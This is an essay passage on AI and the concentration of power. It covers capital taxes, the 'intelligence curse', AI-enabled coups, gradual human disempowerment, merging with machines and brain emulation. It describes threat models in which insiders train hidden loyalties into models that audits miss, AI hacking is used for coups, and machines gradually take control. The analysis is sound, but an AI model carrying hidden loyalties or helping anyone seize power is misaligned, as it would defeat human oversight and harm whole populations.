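Albrecht leaves out what the government does with the revenue, which matters more as the labour share falls. Suppose a 20 percent tax on owners' income reduces investment so much that wages and owners' income both fall by 20 percent, and the government divides the revenue equally among the workers. In the town without AI, each worker would lose $12,000 in wages and receive $6,400. In the town with AI and four times the physical capital, each would lose $12,000 and receive $54,400. Albrecht expects investment to fall more when machines replace workers easily, but workers in the town with AI would still gain unless wages and owners'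 income fell by more than half. His warning is therefore sound for an economy like today's but much weaker for the one Trammell and Patel describe.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi thinks their conclusion follows easily from their assumptions, but he finds it absurd to assume that people will still own the capital, and that governments will still enforce property rights, when machines do everything. If AI systems took control themselves, shares in an AI company might be worth nothing. Zvi also doesn't mind if someone else owns a galaxy, provided that everyone is rich and safe, which a very small tax could pay for in such a wealthy world. He accepts one good reason to worry about inequality, which is that rich people can use their money to gain political power.

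### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Governments have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because people who earn more pay more tax. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove that reason. They compare AI with oil. A government that gets its money from oil can neglect its schools without losing revenue, and countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes and employed almost nobody, its government would be in the same position. AI would be worse than oil in one respect, because oil runs out and rulers have to prepare for that.

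The oil states show that this outcome is common but not inevitable. Autocrats ruled both Oman and Equatorial Guinea, and both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that some rulers spend on welfare because they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, which could detect a revolt early and defeat it.

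Norway is the most encouraging case. It saved its oil income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Pensioners are another reason to doubt that governments care only about workers. They pay relatively little tax and cost a great deal in pensions and health care, yet democracies look after them, clearly in part because they vote. Most of them also paid tax for decades, which strengthens their claim. The intelligence curse is therefore a strong argument about autocracies. In a democracy, its strength depends on whether voters could still remove a government that stopped needing their taxes.

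Drago and Laine suggest judging whether the curse has begun by how much of a state's revenue comes from AI companies. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries start to depend on AI companies the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil, their citizens will have lost much of their bargaining power.

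### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

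A hidden loyalty is especially dangerous because the model that carries it can be copied. Plotters have to persuade human officers one at a time, and any officer they approach may expose the plot. A loyalty trained into one model would be in every copy, so a person who secretly changed the model before the army installed it would not need to persuade anyone else. Today's armies still depend on people, so the first two routes would require governments to give AI systems far more authority than they have so far, though a coup that relied on hacking might require less.

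*mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about wide access rather than sole access. It predicts that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model will spread quickly to competitors and eventually to models that anyone can download. Smaller groups could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. Keeping such a system within one company gives that company's leaders a dangerous advantage, but releasing it to everyone makes it available to people plotting a coup. Giving it to several institutions that can check one another, such as a legislature, the courts and more than one company, would reduce both dangers without eliminating them.

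Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might keep some power even if nobody needed their labour, because many could still do serious damage, for instance with an engineered virus. A commenter replied that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a government that runs on machines. The commenter is right that the ability to do such damage would be poor protection. A government that feared its citizens might also watch them more closely instead of sharing power with them.

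### How concentrated is AI today?

The money going into AI hardware comes from very few companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent on the year before, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter earnings. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its to about $200 billion. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go to the owners of computers and robots if AI can do every essential task, so owning this hardware may eventually matter more than owning the software.

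The laboratories' revenues are growing fast, but the latest figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from a reported $40 billion or more in August. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised figures usually multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, so they overstate a year's revenue if sales fall. They also don't measure profit, and both companies spend heavily on computing.

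Developers restrict access to their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected organisations. The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full capability to a small group of testers. Customers can also lose ordinary access. In August, OpenAI said it intended to cut off Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, after SpaceX bought it.

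Governments control access too. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres in its forecast.

These controls have not given American companies a monopoly. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify. In late September, Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its best open model on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap is still that small, a company can't charge much for abilities that are a few months old, and no government can rely on keeping them from others for long.

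Competition among the leading AI companies is also strong. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first place on the same index, and three weeks later Anthropic led by several points. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen, by more than a hundredfold in the case of matching GPT-3.5. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey.

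Millions of people can rent the same model cheaply while a few companies own the computers it runs on. Because these companies compete, customers currently get much of the benefit. Competition would do less for people who had lost their wages and had nothing to spend, and it would not stop a company's leaders from secretly using a better model before releasing it.

### Ways of spreading control

Control has two parts, collecting the income from AI systems and deciding what they do. Most proposals change only one of them.

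| Measure | Who collects the income | Who controls the systems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that pays for a basic income | The public gets part | Owners | Owners can invest less or move abroad |
| Tax on AI use | The public gets part | Owners | Revenue may dwindle |
| Broad shareholding | The public gets dividends | Depends on voting rights | People may sell their shares |
| Public ownership | The government | The government | Rulers gain both money and control |
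| Access rules | Owners | Several institutions | Useless once the weights are public |
| Outside audit | Owners | Owners, with less secrecy | Auditors can miss hidden behaviour |

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone. How much it reduces inequality depends on who pays for it and whether it keeps up with the economy. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year with a constant population, a fixed payment that started at 20 percent of average income would be worth only 3 percent of it after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying the payment to income from capital, but expect capital owners to lobby against that.

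They are less hopeful about a tax on AI use, often called a token tax. It could work well at first, because few people own AI companies. But they expect software to become so plentiful that its share of income shrinks towards zero, while the computers and robots it runs on stay scarce. A government that taxed only the software would then collect very little.

Taxing hardware is difficult because owners can build it elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, it would take about a decade for that country to have twice as much capital as the other. At a 100 percent return, it would take less than a year. Land can't move, but all natural resources together account for only about 5 percent of income worldwide, so taxing them could not do much to limit inequality.

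Broad shareholding, or universal basic capital, would give everyone an equal stake in companies instead of a payment. The dividends would grow with the companies, so nobody would have to keep raising them. Under one proposal, large firms would give some of their shares to a public fund. A government could base each firm's contribution on its sales in the country, so that the firm couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. Growiec and colleagues would not let people sell their stakes, because the poorest would probably sell first and ownership would become concentrated again.

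Shares don't always bring control, however. Mark Zuckerberg owns a small minority of Meta's shares but holds a majority of the votes, so millions of citizens with ordinary shares could receive dividends but have no say in what the company built. If the public fund voted on their behalf, its managers would have great power, and citizens would need some way to remove them.

Public ownership would take both income and control away from private owners. In a country like Norway, voters could insist on sharing the proceeds. In an autocracy, it would create the situation Drago and Laine fear, where the ruler has a large income and doesn't need taxpayers. It would also make the first kind of AI-enabled coup easier, since the head of state would already control the systems.

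Access rules and audits are meant to prevent coups and would not raise anyone's income. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to share powerful capabilities among several institutions, and to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. Requiring more than one person to approve changes to a model's instructions would take little effort, and it would restore some of the need for cooperation that AI removes.

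Audits of this kind are still weak. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The public version of METR's October review of Anthropic left out much of the evidence, and the review examined the speed of research, not hidden loyalties. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would need to see the training data and the record of who had changed the model, and could still miss one that affected the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances.

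## Could people keep control in the long run by joining with machines?

Shares, taxes and audits can spread control among people, but they can't guarantee that people will keep it. If machines do most cognitive work for a century, even the families and companies that first owned them may lose control. Some technologists think people could avoid this by merging with machines, either through implants or by running copies of their minds on computers.

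### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody seized power and no AI system rebelled. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

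Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. If machines did the work, companies would have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply one another, for example with data centres. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster competitors.

Culture depends on people too. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually died out with them, but if AI systems wrote and spread ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. States need taxpayers and soldiers, a central point of the intelligence curse argument. They also need people to write and interpret laws, and laws drafted by AI might become too complex for citizens to challenge without their own AI system.

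Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one of these systems would make up for people's loss of influence in the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can still buy food, but they rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose two investment funds each start with $1 billion and earn 10 percent a year. The first pays its human owners 3 percent a year and grows by 7 percent. AI managers run the second and reinvest everything. After 50 years the first fund has $29 billion and the second has $117 billion. The human owners' share of the total has fallen from half to a fifth, and after 100 years it is 6 percent.

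Relative losses can become absolute ones, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs. If the price of land rose in line with the two funds' combined wealth, the owners' income after 50 years would buy only 40 percent as much land as it did at the start. Farmland and energy might become too expensive for people while entertainment was almost free.

### Do people need to match the machines they direct?

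Owners and voters might be able to direct aligned AI systems without being nearly as capable, just as shareholders can vote out a chip company's board without understanding chip design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through a special kind of company, responds to fears of disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

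This is a good reply to the view that the less capable party must lose. Voters could ban funds with no human beneficiaries, and aligned systems could warn them when their influence was shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and stay competitive.

But obedient AI systems would not be enough to keep people in control if each obeyed a different owner. Every company's AI might maximise profit as instructed, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. A law could slow all the companies in one country, but that country might then fall behind countries without such a law. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control.

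Being an early owner may not help for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. If a war or a shortage of chips stopped that progress while essential jobs still needed people, workers would keep some bargaining power. But people would face the same problem again if progress resumed.

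### The case for merging

Musk hopes people can keep up with AI by merging with it, and Kurzweil expects a similar merger. Sam Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* argues that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Without one, Altman guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.

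Altman used "merge" loosely, to mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun. His later essay, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, adds that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026 he described OpenAI's aim more modestly, as building tools to "augment and elevate people", according to The Nation (2026). *Humanity's Next Leap*, however, predicts that people will need to fuse with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world.

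Altman's evidence that the merge has begun is a weak argument for it, because it describes people losing control to machines. He wrote that "our phones control us" and that he found it very hard to resist what algorithms steered him to do.

The argument that merging would prevent conflict has another problem. If an AI system already shares a person's aims, the two have no reason to fight and don't need to merge. If it doesn't, connecting it to her brain won't change its aims, and an implant that can send signals into her brain would give the AI a new way to influence her. Merging would align their interests only if the AI depended on her, as mitochondria depend on the cells they live in.

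### Would the slower partner keep a say?

Suppose an AI system takes one minute to make a business decision, and the person joined to it takes another ten to think it over. Together they need 11 minutes, so a competitor that uses the same AI alone can make 11 decisions in the time the pair makes one. If an implant made the person think ten times faster, the pair would still need two minutes. No implant comes close to doing that today, and the AI would probably get faster in the meantime.

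She could keep up much better by considering only one decision in every hundred. The average decision would then take 1.1 minutes, 10 percent longer than with the AI alone. But she would influence the other 99 only through general instructions, which she could give by telephone. Occasional human control therefore adds little delay and doesn't require a merge.

A company would pay a person with a brain implant to think more slowly than an AI if she knew something the AI didn't, or if the law required her approval. Otherwise it would save money by leaving her out, because she needs food, housing and years of education. If she owned the company, she could insist on staying involved, but her power would come from ownership rather than from the implant.

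The human part of a merged mind might also become less important, even if it never disappears. Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the machine part of people's thinking would far exceed the biological part. A merged person might then sincerely call a choice her own when it came almost entirely from software. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a similar danger with ordinary AI assistants. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but the teams' output no longer reflects the values of the people on them, important work could drift away from those values even with a person on every team.

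### Copying a brain: scanning, modelling and running

Whole brain emulation would remove the slow biological part and keep the human mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A language model trained on a woman's diary could simulate her writing, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would reproduce the processes in her brain that cause her behaviour, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

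The scanning destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Before compression, images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill 2 billion one-terabyte drives.

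Modelling turns a connectome, the map of a brain's connections, into a simulation. The map shows how many connections link two neurons but not how strong they are, how they change with learning, or how the brain's chemistry affects them. Researchers try to fill these gaps with recordings from living animals, but nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain.

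Running a large brain model takes a great deal of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a mouse. At the same rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need at least 1.3 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 4,500 of the largest AI chips available in 2025. Moving signals between the chips quickly enough is another bottleneck.

The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's would cost $8.6 trillion. Better software could greatly reduce these costs, but mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

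### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains that every model neuron has the same threshold because nobody can measure the threshold of each real one. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

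In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed the virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the system more carefully. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few chosen neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate software, already trained to imitate flies, moves the legs. The model doesn't learn, and it largely leaves out hunger and other internal states.

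*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the brain model contributes very little to the virtual fly's behaviour. A short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agrees that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

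Six months later, researchers published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord, which helps turn the brain's commands into leg movements and was missing from Eon's model. Programmers soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly shown playing Beat Saber had been trained on a single track and barely used its vision.

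Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. It looks very unlikely to meet that deadline. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and by late 2025 the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail was one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole.

Nobody knows how exact a brain emulation has to be. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* was optimistic because artificial neural networks keep working when engineers delete connections or round off their weights. Another replied that such errors are mostly random and tend to cancel out, whereas a tiny dose of LSD has a dramatic effect because it changes signalling across the whole brain. An emulation with one chemical process slightly wrong everywhere could seem normal in simple tests but still think very differently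 from the original.

### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a world where emulations arrive before other AI can match people. Companies repeatedly copy the few hundred most productive people, and many of the copies exist only long enough to finish one task. The economy grows far too fast for ordinary people to compete, and they live on their investments if they have any.

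Wages fall because copying is cheap. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and an emulation of her costs $5 an hour to run. As long as copies can charge more than $5, someone can profit by making another, so competition pushes the price down towards $5. The copies then earn just enough to pay for their computers. Neither the original lawyer nor her human colleagues can live on that.

This race could not start on present hardware. If each of those 4,500 chips used 700 watts, as an H100 does, an emulation running at a person's normal speed would need about 3 megawatts, or 150,000 times the power of a brain. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $250 an hour. That cost would have to fall fiftyfold to reach $5 an hour.

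An emulation would have some advantages over other AI for keeping people in control. It would begin with human motives, and with enough hardware it could think fast enough to supervise other machines. A government could run emulations of several trusted judges and require them to agree before an AI system did anything dangerous.

But an emulation could lose the freedom to refuse work, which gives human workers their power. Google's employees could refuse to work on a military contract. If an emulated engineer refused, her owner could delete that copy and restart her from a file saved before she had heard of the contract. The owner could also try 1,000 versions of the request and keep the copy that agreed. Laws could give emulations rights over their own files, but enforcing them would be difficult because an emulation could be stolen on a set of drives.

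Elections would be difficult too. If every copy could vote, a rich candidate could create a million supporters the week before, but barring copies from voting would leave most of the minds in Hanson's world with no say in how it was run.

Emulation may also come too late to help. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, while AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on a competing route. If general AI arrives first, people will need another way to control it.

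### How high could each route go?

Better genes or implants might raise human ability a long way, but a brain still has to fit in a body.

| Limit | Enhanced person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1.35 litres of brain, perhaps somewhat more | Many buildings linked by cable |
| Energy | About 20 watts for the brain | Whatever power stations can supply |
| Working life | Roughly 40 years, after about 25 years of growing up | As long as someone keeps the files and replaces the hardware |

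Doubling the brain's volume would make the head about a quarter wider and raise the brain's power use to perhaps 40 watts. Longer lives would help more, since a researcher who worked for 200 years could keep building on what she knew. Neither change would let her think twice as fast or be in two places at once.

If the human brain does 10^15 operations a second, as assumed earlier, each operation takes about 2 × 10^−14 joules, roughly a thirty-fifth of what an H100 uses. However, physics allows machines to become far more efficient. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as the Landauer limit. If an operation erases 1,000 bits (a rough assumption), the minimum energy per operation is about 1/7,000 of what the brain uses and 1/230,000 of what the chip uses.

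Machines could exceed the total computation of all human brains without getting near that limit. The world's 8 billion brains together use about 160 gigawatts, roughly a twentieth of the world's electricity supply, so machines as efficient as brains could match their computation using existing power stations. Bengio's doubts still apply, since more computation may not produce much greater intelligence. Emulations would have the same limits on speed and numbers as the machines, but the quality of their thinking would stay human unless someone redesigned them.

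### Power without superior intelligence

If machines can ultimately become much more capable than people, people can't expect to keep control by staying more capable than machines. Enhancement or merging could narrow the gap for a while, but a fully artificial system could keep improving after the brain had reached its limits.

Even if machines can become more capable than enhanced people, they wouldn't necessarily rule. Elected politicians give orders to generals who know more about war and command the weapons. The generals obey partly out of habit and belief, and partly because their soldiers might refuse to join a coup. AI systems successfully trained to accept lawful orders could be more reliable than generals, and high intelligence doesn't require a desire for power. Chimpanzees had no such chance to keep control over humans, because they didn't design us or choose our aims.

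*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people can also keep formal authority after losing real power. The Merovingian kings of the Franks gradually left more of their government to officials called mayors of the palace. By the late seventh century the mayors controlled the army and the royal estates, though kings still sat on the throne. The kings could no longer replace the people who governed for them, and in 751 one mayor, Pepin the Short, deposed the last Merovingian and became king himself. A parliament that could switch to another company's AI, or manage without any for a month, would be in a much stronger position than those kings were.
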